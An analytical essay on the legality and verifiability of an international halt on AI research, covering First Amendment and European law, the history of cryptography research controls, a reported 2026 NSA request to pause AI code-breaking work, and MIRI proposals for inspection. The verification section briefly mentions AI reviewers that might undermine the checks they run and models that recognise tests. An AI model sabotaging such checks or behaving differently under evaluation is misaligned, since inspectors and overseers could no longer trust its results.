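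The one American attempt to control model weights was a Commerce Department rule of January 2025. It would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but it exempted any model whose weights were public. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

### Could a treaty change the answer?

A treaty can give Congress powers it would otherwise lack. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a law protecting migratory birds because it carried out a treaty with Britain, although the states argued that the subject belonged to them. A treaty would add little to Congress's power over AI, since Congress can already regulate a large interstate industry.

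A treaty cannot give the government power over speech that the First Amendment denies it. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), which concerned military trials of soldiers' wives overseas, four justices wrote that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), the Court struck down a ban on signs criticising foreign governments near their embassies. Officials had argued that international law required them to protect the dignity of diplomats, but the Court held that this did not justify suppressing criticism.

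A treaty might still help persuade a judge. Courts usually defer to the government on foreign affairs, and a judge would find it hard to dismiss a danger as imaginary if the United States and China had both made large sacrifices to prevent it. But the judge could accept the danger and still find that the limits on compute and weights dealt with it well enough without censorship.

American negotiators have a standard way around such conflicts. When the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it declined the duty to ban war propaganda and incitement to hatred, so far as that duty conflicted with free speech. The United States could do the same with the publishing clause in Article VIII and keep the rest of a halt agreement. But Chinese negotiators would be unlikely to accept an agreement that restricted what their researchers could publish and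 left American researchers free.

### China and Europe

The Chinese government would meet few legal obstacles. Its state secrets law, revised in 2024, lets officials classify scientific and technological matters that affect national security. Inventors need a security review before applying abroad to patent something invented in China. The commerce ministry keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The ministry added personalised recommendation technology to the catalogue in 2020, while the United States was pressing for a sale of TikTok. China's constitution promises freedom of speech and of scientific research, but Chinese courts cannot strike down a law for violating it.

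These rules mainly govern secrets held by institutions and technology transferred through trade, investment or cooperation, so it is less clear how they would apply to a company that publishes a paper openly. Beijing could settle that with a new regulation. The larger obstacle is that DeepSeek, Alibaba and others have built their international standing on open releases. The secrets law could also hinder the joint inspections that MIRI's later draft requires.

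European courts start by asking whether a restriction is proportionate, meaning that it goes no further than its purpose requires. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research "shall be free of constraint", but it allows limits that are proportionate and set out in law. Germany's constitution protects research and teaching more strongly, and a legislature can restrict them only to protect another constitutional value, such as human life. Preventing human extinction would qualify, but the government would still have to show that the particular ban helped and that no milder measure would be enough.

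The European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds Britain, allows governments to block publication in advance, but courts must scrutinize such bans very carefully. The best-known case concerned *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a retired British intelligence officer. The British government had stopped newspapers from reporting the book's contents. In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the ban up to July 1987, when the book came out in the United States, but found that keeping it in place after that violated the Convention. A ban on publishing a training method would be similarly hard to defend once a laboratory abroad had published it.

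A Dutch case comes closest to what a treaty on AI research would require. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The Dutch government insisted that he get an export licence before publishing the results in an American journal. He applied under protest and received one, and his employer then challenged the requirement. EU export rules exempt basic scientific research, but a court ruled in 2013 that the exemption did not cover his paper. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the government had been right to require a licence.

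In Europe, as in America, a treaty would not settle whether such limits are lawful. In the *Kadi* case, the EU had frozen a man's assets to carry out a UN Security Council decision. The EU's highest court annulled the order in 2008 because he had been given no fair chance to defend himself. A researcher whose work the Research Controls division had banned could bring a similar complaint.

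## What happened when governments tried to control cryptography research?

Governments have often persuaded scientists to withhold results without going to court. The longest-running case is cryptography, the study of making and breaking codes. It is probably the closest precedent for limits on AI algorithms, because a new code is mathematics that anyone might work out independently.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's own. Until the 1970s, the NSA and its counterparts abroad employed most of the people doing serious work on cryptography. Between 1970 and 1974, staff at the British agency GCHQ worked out how two people could exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept this from the public until 1997, but its lead over academic researchers lasted only four to six years. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of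 Stanford published the same idea in 1976. A year later, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described a practical version, now called RSA, which was close to one that a GCHQ mathematician had found in 1973.

### Pressure without a statute

The NSA feared that academic work would alert foreign governments to flaws in their codes and lead them to adopt better ones, leaving the United States able to read fewer of their messages. It also feared that academics would publish methods resembling those the US government used, helping foreign powers attack American communications. The House Committee on Government Operations described both concerns in its 1980 report, which is the best contemporary account of the dispute.

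In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American academic research, to object to its support for cryptography. They suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control of the field. The NSF's staff had found almost two years earlier that no such directive covered research. The visitors said they would have to get a law passed. The NSF agreed to let NSA staff judge the technical quality of grant proposals. Three weeks later one of the visitors described this as a promise to consider the security implications of grants, but the NSF had made no such promise.

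That July an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the main professional body for electrical engineers, warning that academics who discussed their cryptography research could face prosecution under the export laws. A Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had acted on his own, as a member of that body. Universities took the letter seriously anyway. At a conference that October, Hellman presented his students' results himself on the advice of Stanford's lawyers. MIT waited several months to mail copies of the RSA paper while its lawyers considered the risk. Both sets of results came out, so Meyer's threat only delayed the field by some months.

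The NSA did have some legal power over inventors, through the patent secrecy orders described earlier. In 1978 it had one placed on a cipher device by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and another on a radio scrambler by Carl Nicolai and three co-inventors. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error. Middle managers had requested it without noticing that the material was already in print. Inman personally authorized the Nicolai order because his reviewers disagreed about whether the device merited secrecy, and he thought that in such cases the agency should "err on the side of national security". After a public outcry, the agency lifted both orders within the year.

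Inman changed the procedure so that a board of senior staff had to agree to any new secrecy order. He told the House committee that the agency had cancelled 62 orders in one recent year and had seven left, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old. He also pointed out that nobody would have considered a secrecy order if Davida had simply published in a journal.

Control over research funding affected more people. In 1978 the NSF's director suggested that the NSA run its own small programme of unclassified university research, worth perhaps $2 million to $3 million, an idea Inman found "most attractive". In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his latest proposal, and when he asked why, an official called it an "interagency matter". Inman phoned him the next day to say that the NSA wanted to fund the work itself. Adleman told *Science* that he would refuse.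 He feared that the NSA might later classify his results and cut off his money if he objected, and he saw no fair process for contesting that.

Rivest complained about the same episode, worried that officials were stretching the boundary of cryptography to cover basic research. Adleman's research concerned what makes a computation hard or easy, one of the basic questions of computer science. MIRI's proposed Research Controls division could stretch its categories of AI research in the same way.

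In October 1978, Inman gave the first press interview by any NSA director and indicated that the agency would like authority similar to what the Atomic Energy Act gave officials over nuclear information. He did not condemn all outside research, and a few months later he said it could benefit the public as well as the government. At a hearing in March 1980, Davida and the historian David Kahn opposed any limit on studying cryptography.

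The House committee sided mostly with the academics. It found no law, policy or regulation that gave the NSA control over public cryptography research, and "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in the field were born classified. But it warned that if Congress waited to legislate, cryptographic information might acquire that status anyway, through regulation or by agreement, and Congress did not pass such legislation.

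### Voluntary review

The academics and the NSA settled on a compromise. In 1981 a panel convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the agency before publishing. The agency could ask authors to change or withhold a paper, and they could refuse. Davida, who sat on the panel, dissented. In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, told a scientific meeting that Congress would probably impose something harsher if researchers did not cooperate, but Congress never did. He thought similar reviews might suit other fields, including computer hardware and crop forecasts.

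A scheme like this works only when an author takes part and the draft hasn't already reached other people. In 1989, after the NSA objected, Xerox agreed to hold back a paper by its employee Ralph Merkle on a new encryption method. A copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet.

The government's compulsory powers worked no better once an idea was public. In January 1987 the Patent Office, at the Army's request, ordered Shamir and two colleagues in Israel to keep secret an invention they had already presented at conferences. The government withdrew the order within days.

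### Export rules and their end

The export rules were much harder to avoid than voluntary review, because they applied to products. Like Daniel Bernstein, companies needed a licence to send encryption software abroad, and they usually shipped a weaker version to foreign customers. Some shipped the weaker version to everyone, since maintaining two was expensive.

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and people soon copied it abroad. Federal authorities investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover. Volunteers in Norway later scanned a printed edition and rebuilt a working program from it.

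The government also tried to shape the encryption that people used. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, a device that would encrypt communications while government agencies held copies of the keys. Companies and security researchers opposed it, as Castro (2026) recalls in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*. The computer scientist Matt Blaze then found a serious flaw in the design, and the administration eventually abandoned it. If the rules of the time had kept outsiders from studying codes, the government might have deployed the chip without learning about the flaw.

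A National Research Council panel concluded in 1996 that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and recommended relaxing the export rules. Most of the panel's members had seen classified evidence, which makes their conclusion more persuasive than the same one from industry. In January 2000 the government let companies export strong encryption to most customers after a single review, and let anyone post source code online after notifying officials. By then the government was running an open competition to choose its own new encryption standard, and that October it announced that a Belgian design had won.

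The controls delayed papers by months and strong encryption in ordinary products by several years. They delayed products longer because companies had to obey customs rules and risked losing sales, while professors publishing proofs did not. The controls didn't stop researchers from discovering the main ideas or foreigners from learning them. The NSA may have gained from foreign governments using weak codes for longer, but only the agency knows what it read as a result.

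### The requests of 2026

The NSA returned to the subject when AI models became good at the relevant mathematics. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that AI companies and the Trump administration had discussed the matter privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA, and a government office that tests AI models, that they were progressing much faster than expected. The companies had not broken the encryption in common use but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

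The public learned of this through confusing announcements. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA urged organisations to move quickly to newer encryption standards, saying that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems now in use. Eight large technology companies endorsed the call. The same day, however, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", Caputo and colleagues report.

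Accounts of what the government asked for, and what the companies did about it, differ:

- The Information reported on 30 November that OpenAI had kept its models away from mathematics that might break encryption.
- The *New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the request was already weeks old, and neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied it.
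- The joint statement that Anthropic and OpenAI issued on 5 December did not mention a pause.
- Reuters reported on 6 December, in a story carried by Geo News, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. Its sources were two unnamed people. They said that Google's work had come to a near standstill in November, and one said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.
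- VandeHei, writing the same day, agreed that the administration had asked for a pause but said it was unclear whether every company had complied.

These accounts can mostly be reconciled. In their statement the two companies defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release, so they may have stopped looking for new attacks but continued that testing. Anthropic published a theoretical result about the newer standards on 30 November. If its work stopped in October, the pause must have allowed it to publish at least some finished research. The government almost certainly made a request, since three news organisations report one from their own sources, but how much work stopped is uncertain.

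The White House circulated the companies' statement along with one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who leads the administration's task force on superintelligence. In the remarks that Caputo and colleagues quote, Clayton praised cooperation between the companies and the government as essential to commercial leadership and national security, and reminded the companies of commitments they had made in an earlier accord with the White House. He didn't say whether the government had asked anyone to stop.

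The NSA may go further by requiring people in the AI industry to hold US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, according to Reuters' sources. It may also require companies to show it significant code-breaking findings first and to limit what their customers can do with commercial models. The agency has shared its proposals with the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. Officials often require clearances for private employees on government contracts but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

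### The government's reasons

The NSA has not publicly explained a request to pause, so we have to infer its reasons. *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (Chan, 2026) reports the agency's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later. This is a good argument for delay, because new encryption protects future messages but not those that someone has already copied. The longer it takes an adversary to get a working method, the less useful the stored messages will be in most cases.

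VandeHei reports another fear among intelligence officials, that China could steal the companies' work and build on it. The companies are responsible for their own security, and even a partial result could save a rival a lot of effort. On this view, it is safer for a company not to make a discovery than to make it and protect it badly. That supports not only keeping the research secret but stopping it, as MIRI's drafters want to do with training methods.

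On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. He described encryption as something of a special case, so his support doesn't extend to government control of AI research in general. OpenAI also has reasons to stay on good terms with the administration, which can delay its products. According to VandeHei, the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and the NSA examines such models more closely than the public knew.

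### The objections

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do whatever research American ones could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a similar argument that week, and Anthropic and OpenAI cited it in their statement. According to their summary, she argued that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

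The companies' own experience supports this, since Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, apparently within months of each other. If two laboratories could do that, a third with a comparable model probably could too. But both are American companies with similar resources, so their experience is weaker evidence of how soon a Chinese laboratory would follow. Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones, and one source said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. Together, these figures suggest that most of the lead has gone, assuming that Chinese laboratories are working on code-breaking and are as far behind in cryptography as they are in general.

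A short delay in publication could still be worthwhile because defenders need only enough time to replace the affected systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace their own encryption several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. If other organisations moved that fast, keeping the findings secret for a year would prevent much of the harm. But many have fewer engineers and older equipment, and will probably take years.

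Castro, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objects that limits on finding flaws would leave American consumers, companies and the government more exposed. He wants open research combined with responsible disclosure, in which researchers privately report a flaw to those who can fix it before publishing. Cryptographers trust a code because many people have tried and failed to break it, so that trust would be less justified if fewer honest researchers tried.

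On publication, his position is fairly close to what the companies have done, so the disagreement is mainly about whether they should stop searching for flaws. That depends on whether finding another flaw would help defenders. They already know that they need to move to the new standards, so a pause on finding further attacks on the old systems would do them little harm. A flaw in the new standards would matter far more, because organisations are about to spend years installing them. Castro's objection is strongest here, since a pause that covered those standards would be a serious mistake.

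Clearances would cause a different problem, because the companies employ researchers from many countries. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers could be barred from seeing their own work if it was classified. The companies would have to seek exemptions for them or give the most important work to American staff. Adleman had a similar worry in 1980 about losing control of his results.

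Critics also doubt that the NSA is the right agency to receive findings first. It is supposed to protect American communications, but it also benefits from flaws that nobody else knows about. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Soghoian as saying that outsiders never know whether the agency's "sword or the shield" is in charge. Castro points to documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, which showed that the NSA had secretly worked to undermine encryption, including by influencing a public standard that the government later withdrew. A rule letting the agency see findings first would be easier to defend if it also set a deadline for telling those who could fix the problem, but neither Reuters nor Axios mentions one.

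### How far the comparison goes

The events of 2026 are an imperfect precedent for a ban on AI research, partly because they concern what AI models can discover. The reported request does not stop Anthropic or Google from developing better training methods. Their models will presumably keep getting better at mathematics, including the mathematics of codes, while the companies refrain from using them to study codes. MIRI's drafts would instead restrict the methods that make models stronger and leave most specific applications alone.

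Organisations can also remove most of the danger from a code-breaking result by replacing the encryption it breaks. After that, the method mostly threatens messages that someone has already stored, and the government can let researchers publish it. No comparable upgrade would make a cheaper way of training powerful models harmless, so training methods would have to stay secret for as long as the models were dangerous. In the 1970s and 1980s, secrecy seldom lasted long once outsiders had started working on a subject.

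To whatever extent the government got its way in 2026, it did so by asking. Asking worked less well in the 1970s because the government was dealing with professors at many universities and a funding agency that wouldn't give up its grants. Three companies that depend on the government's goodwill are easier to persuade. Officials who wanted AI companies to withhold training methods could probably get a good deal of cooperation without a new law, at least for a time.

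An informal arrangement has drawbacks, though. In 1977 the NSF could check the NSA's claims of authority and find them baseless, but outsiders in 2026 have no published order to check. A researcher who thinks the pause is too broad has nothing to appeal. The government could change the terms privately, and a company could ignore them just as privately. The House committee's 1980 warning that cryptographic information might become born secret "by regulation or by agreement" describes this situation rather well.

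The request is also not a complete halt, because the NSA can presumably continue its own code-breaking, as the government continued its centrifuge work after asking four companies to stop. Foreign laboratories are also free to continue. An agreement that bound China would partly answer Soghoian's objection, but Washington currently treats China as the main reason for secrecy.

Secret AI methods may also escape more slowly than the history of cryptography suggests. A mathematician who hears about a new code can often check the idea with a pencil or an ordinary computer. A laboratory that hears a rumour about a training method has to run experiments to find out whether it works, and these need a lot of computing power if the benefits appear only in large runs. Such methods may stay secret longer than cryptographic ones did, particularly if a treaty also limits large runs. Methods that work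 well on small machines would probably spread about as easily as RSA.

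## Could anyone check compliance, or would the ideas spread anyway?

Governments that agreed to ban a training method would each want to know that the others had stopped working on it, but research leaves fewer traces than a missile silo or a uranium plant. In the most detailed study of the problem, Scher lists 28 mechanisms for verifying a ban on AI research but does not say what the ban should cover.

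Eight of the 28 mechanisms are aimed at covert projects, 12 at organisations that declare themselves to inspectors, and five at chips whose location inspectors already know. The other three would keep capable models, methods and data from spreading. Scher says five of the 28, such as teaching researchers the rules, are not really verification, though they would still give other countries some reassurance.

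He considers three kinds of violator: a government running a secret programme with good security, an established company that mostly obeys the law, and academics or enthusiasts with few resources. A mechanism that works against one can be useless against another. Regular audits might well keep a company honest, but they would not cover a secret state programme.

### Finding a hidden project

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the tools against covert projects. Whistleblowing needs no new technology, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission already has a working model. It pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would add asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and would cancel any contract that stops them from reporting.

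A credible report can show that a project exists and where inspectors should look. A lack of reports is weaker evidence that there is no project, especially a small one. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year would be 87% for a project of 200 people, but only about 10% for a project of ten. A government would also choose the members of a small project for their loyalty, making a report even less likely.

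Under the draft, American and Chinese officials could question people who used to do restricted research or now work close to it, without waiting for anyone to come forward, and could track where they work. Inspectors already have a similar right at chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An interview might reveal that a former training engineer can't explain what his new employer does. But the researcher's home state may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, so someone in a secret state programme would have to answer in front of the state that runs it. Polygraphs would add little. The CIA and the NSA require them, but scientists have not established that they work for screening, and Scher would use them only to prompt further investigation.

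These checks are practical only if they need to cover few people. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named for six recent models and got 2,708. Allowing for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that don't give useful numbers, they put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000. They think only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. Wider definitions could include the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, the million or so employees of the main hardware companies, or the millions or tens of millions with some technical knowledge of AI. Interviewing 5,000 people once a year would mean a manageable 20 interviews every working day, while interviewing 70,000 would mean 280.

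Even the narrowest count is uncertain. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given three months before the draft appeared, Scher (2025) put the staff of the top companies at 1,000 to 2,000. He called verifying the research ban "one of our big question marks". The numbers also cover only today's researchers, while MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades. By then, many of the people with the right skills would be people who are now too young to appear on author lists.

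Scher guesses informally that a ban would cut research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. That would leave 50 to 500 of the 5,000 people, and the DeepSeek-V3 paper lists 199 authors. The remaining effort would probably achieve little if it were scattered among enthusiasts without large clusters, but it could amount to a serious laboratory if one government gathered it in one place. The guess also rests largely on people's fear of prosecution, which would hardly deter someone whose own government had ordered the work. As a partial remedy, Scher proposes that leaders publicly declare restricted research an offence even when a superior orders it.

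Inspectors would eventually have to visit suspected sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections at any site in a member state, and the state cannot refuse, though no member has ever requested one. Under the MIRI draft's weaker version, the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently veto an inspection of its own territory.

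### How many chips does a new method need?

Data centres and chips are the only part of AI research with a notable physical footprint, so the chance of finding a hidden project depends heavily on how many chips it needs. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who also works at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated from the original papers how much computing each had taken to develop.

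About half of the algorithmic innovations studied needed no more hardware than eight H100 chips. A cap on total computation at the level used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would also have allowed about half. Eight H100s cost $200,000 to $300,000 and use roughly as much electricity as eight homes. The MIRI drafts leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide. Sixteen H100s running at full speed could repeat all the training in the 2017 transformer paper in about 40 minutes.

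Barnett's figures probably understate what a hidden project would need. They leave out failed experiments, much of the later work that showed a method held up in large models, and everything invented inside closed laboratories. Compute use has also been rising, by about 2.5-fold a year for innovations that took more than a negligible amount. If the trend continued to 2028, a typical innovation of this kind would take 10^24 FLOP and around 1,000 H100s, which would be much easier to notice. But laboratories that own more chips tend to use more, so part of the growth may reflect greater supply. Barnett expects researchers under a cap to use compute more sparingly.

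A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and could be tested in a few trial steps. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware at once. ZeRO, which spreads the memory needed for training across many processors, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s. A limit on the number of chips might have stopped it, but a limit on total computation would not have.

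Methods that help only at scale are the most favorable case for inspectors. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured logarithmically, to the transformer and the better rule for balancing a model's size against its training text. The benefits of both grow with scale. A small group could have seen that the transformer was good without knowing how much it would help at larger scales. The new balancing rule made little difference at the scales where researchers had worked out the earlier rule, so a small group would have had little reason to adopt it.

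Small tests can also overstate an idea's value. When Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of improvements one at a time, the gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the same improvements used together gave 7.9-fold. A hidden project with a few chips could therefore collect promising ideas, but it would need a larger cluster to learn which ones were useful, and a still larger one to build a powerful model with them. Inspectors are much more likely to find those clusters than a few chips.

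### Checking laboratories that declare themselves

Under a halt, OpenAI or DeepSeek could keep running their existing models for customers. Their staff would still have the skills to improve those models, so inspectors would have to confirm that they weren't doing so.

Scher's first choice is automated code review. An AI system would read all of a company's code, and perhaps its experiment logs and documents, and flag anything that looked like restricted research. Companies already use similar tools to catch bugs. The review could show that the submitted code contains no obviously new training method, but not that the company had submitted all its code. It would also work only if the AI system resisted attempts to fool it and did not itself undermine the check.

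Resident auditors could help with the first problem by noticing work that never reached the reviewer. American nuclear power plants have had full-time government inspectors on site since 1978. An auditor in an AI company would need to be a fairly good AI researcher, though, and the best researchers would already be under suspicion because of the treaty.

Pre-publication review would catch a paper whose authors hadn't realised that their method also worked on general-purpose models, and it would stop the method from reaching readers. It would miss work that people kept to themselves. Registering research plans in advance would miss that work too, though it would allow review before anyone had made the discovery. But as Scher admits, nobody can reliably predict where a line of research will lead.

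Several other mechanisms would produce weaker evidence or depend on unfinished technology:

| Mechanism | What it could show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Signed statements from several independent employees | That they are willing to risk punishment for lying | Little use against a competent state |
| Software that monitors work devices | What researchers do on those devices | Very intrusive, and blind to everything else |
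| Tests of a company's models | Gains in ability that permitted work can't explain | Some models recognise tests, and nobody can predict ability well from compute and data |
| Review of training data | Whether a model learned from forbidden data | Methods for proving what data a model saw are immature |
| Monitoring of chips' power and memory use | Whether chips are training or merely running a model | Works poorly if the treaty allows some experiments |

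Scher warns that governments could use many of these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. That risk is greatest with software on researchers' own devices and smallest with a whistleblower hotline.

### Checking the training run

Scher also thinks highly of having inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for methods that nobody had known before the ban, which doesn't involve watching researchers. A new method would be evidence that someone had done restricted research, and the inspectors could stop the run. The whitelist of approved techniques in MIRI's later draft works this way. Inspectors can check whether a technique is on the list, which is much easier than finding out what thousands of people have been thinking about.

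This check would make a hidden project's discoveries much less valuable, because its owners couldn't use them on the largest clusters. It couldn't cover training on clusters that inspectors haven't found.

It also needs technology that doesn't yet work well enough. Inspectors would have to know that the code they reviewed was the code that ran. Scher's talk describes three approaches. Chips could report what they run, but today's chips aren't secure against a government that owns them and can take them apart. Inspectors could slow the connections between groups of chips, since training requires far more communication than running a finished model. This would stop working if researchers learned to train efficiently over slow connections, which is one reason MIRI wants to ban research on decentralised training. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of an operator's declared work and compare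 the results.

Scher thinks whistleblower schemes, interviews, signed statements and ordinary intelligence work could start almost at once, but most chip monitoring could not. To cover this gap, the MIRI draft would require inspectors to stay on site and operators to switch off chips when inspectors couldn't rule out forbidden uses.

### Inspectors and secrets

Foreign inspectors who read a company's training code would learn what the company hides from its competitors. The MIRI team lists leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of its plan.

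Arms-control inspectors have often been able to avoid this problem. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they could weigh vehicles leaving a factory, and sometimes X-ray them, without entering the factory. The International Atomic Energy Agency watches nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and can account for uranium without learning how anyone would design a bomb. Inspectors could count chips in a similar way, but checking compliance with a ban on methods requires a person or program to examine the methods.

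Scher proposes an automated reviewer that would report only whether the code broke the rules. Human inspectors would see the code only if the reviewer raised an alarm. American officials and Chinese engineers would both have to trust the reviewer, and each side would suspect anything the other had built. The code's secrecy would also be lost in the cases that matter most, since a company that denied a violation could hardly prove its point without showing people the code.

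Under the whitelist, inspectors would look only for permitted techniques, so the treaty body wouldn't need to write a dangerous document describing each forbidden one. But a company that wanted to use its own unpublished method in a permitted run would have to get it listed, and so disclose it at least to the international body. Many companies would probably use published methods instead. Security officials would worry that if the agreement collapsed, whichever country had learned more from the inspections would restart with an advantage.

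A ban on publication is easy to check because anyone can read the journals, but it would make the ban on research harder to check. The International Atomic Energy Agency collects scientific papers to look for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and Scher suggests doing the same for AI. A sudden stop in publication can also be a clue, as it was for the Soviet physicist Flyorov in 1942, but a rival could learn nothing from it if the law required everyone to stop.

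### How methods travel without papers

People take what they know with them when they change jobs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had Chinese undergraduate backgrounds, and that high turnover moves knowledge quickly between organisations and countries. It also explains that contracts and trade secret law can protect specific information, but not an engineer's general skill and judgement. A halt would leave fewer rival laboratories to move to, but former staff would keep their knowledge.

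Companies have the least control over ideas that spread through theft. In 2023, an intruder gained access to internal details of OpenAI's AI development. Scher doubts that any company's security would withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state. He adds that the thief might keep the ideas secret too, so one theft would not necessarily spread them to everyone.

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, also lets a rival learn from a model without knowing how its developer made it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot, which has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train its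 Kimi K3 model. A ban on releasing weights or publishing papers wouldn't prevent distillation, which requires only a customer account. Laboratories slow down or block accounts that appear to be extracting answers in bulk.

Researchers can also find the same method for themselves. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning but did not publish the training method. About ten weeks later DeepSeek showed a model that it said matched o1-preview in mathematics, and in January 2025 it published R1 along with a working method.

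Some American officials thought DeepSeek had copied from OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he gave no details. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face told Scientific American, in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without OpenAI's answers. If he is right, keeping its own recipe secret gave OpenAI a lead of a few months. OpenAI's announcement may have been the most useful clue, since every competitor could learn from it that the approach worked.

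### How long does a secret last?

Several groups measure how long the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Because the leading closed laboratories publish little about their methods, this lag is a reasonable proxy for how long a secret method takes to spread, which nobody can time directly. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking skills, as does an October 2026 result in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests, eight of which use questions that aren't public.

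| Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall index, earlier estimate | 3 |
| Epoch AI, overall index, since January 2026 | 4 |
| AISI, hacking, models released January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| AISI, hacking, models tested in 2026 | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 |

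The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. Even so, every estimate is under a year. AISI cautions that its results don't show whether open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking skill that two closed models made in April 2026.

These delays occur under today's partial secrecy. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, can read each other's published methods, and all of them can query the closed models. A treaty that stopped the followers as well as the leaders from publishing would probably lengthen the delay, though nobody has evidence of how much. Secrecy may not cause most of the lag, since the followers also have fewer chips.

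Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They took 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and modelled each one's score on a hard knowledge test as

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log c + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon$$

Here *Y* is a transformed score, *c* is training compute, δ is the progress that all developers share in a given period, ν is a particular developer's lasting advantage, and ε is whatever remains. Developer advantages accounted for about 14% of the differences in score across the full sample. Some developers got up to 61 times more from a unit of compute than small, lesser-known ones did.

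This is decent evidence that companies keep some know-how to themselves for years, because a method that everyone quickly copied would show up as shared progress. But the developer term also reflects better data and access to strong models to distil from, and it predicts the efficiency of individual models poorly. After allowing for the developer and the date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was still 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

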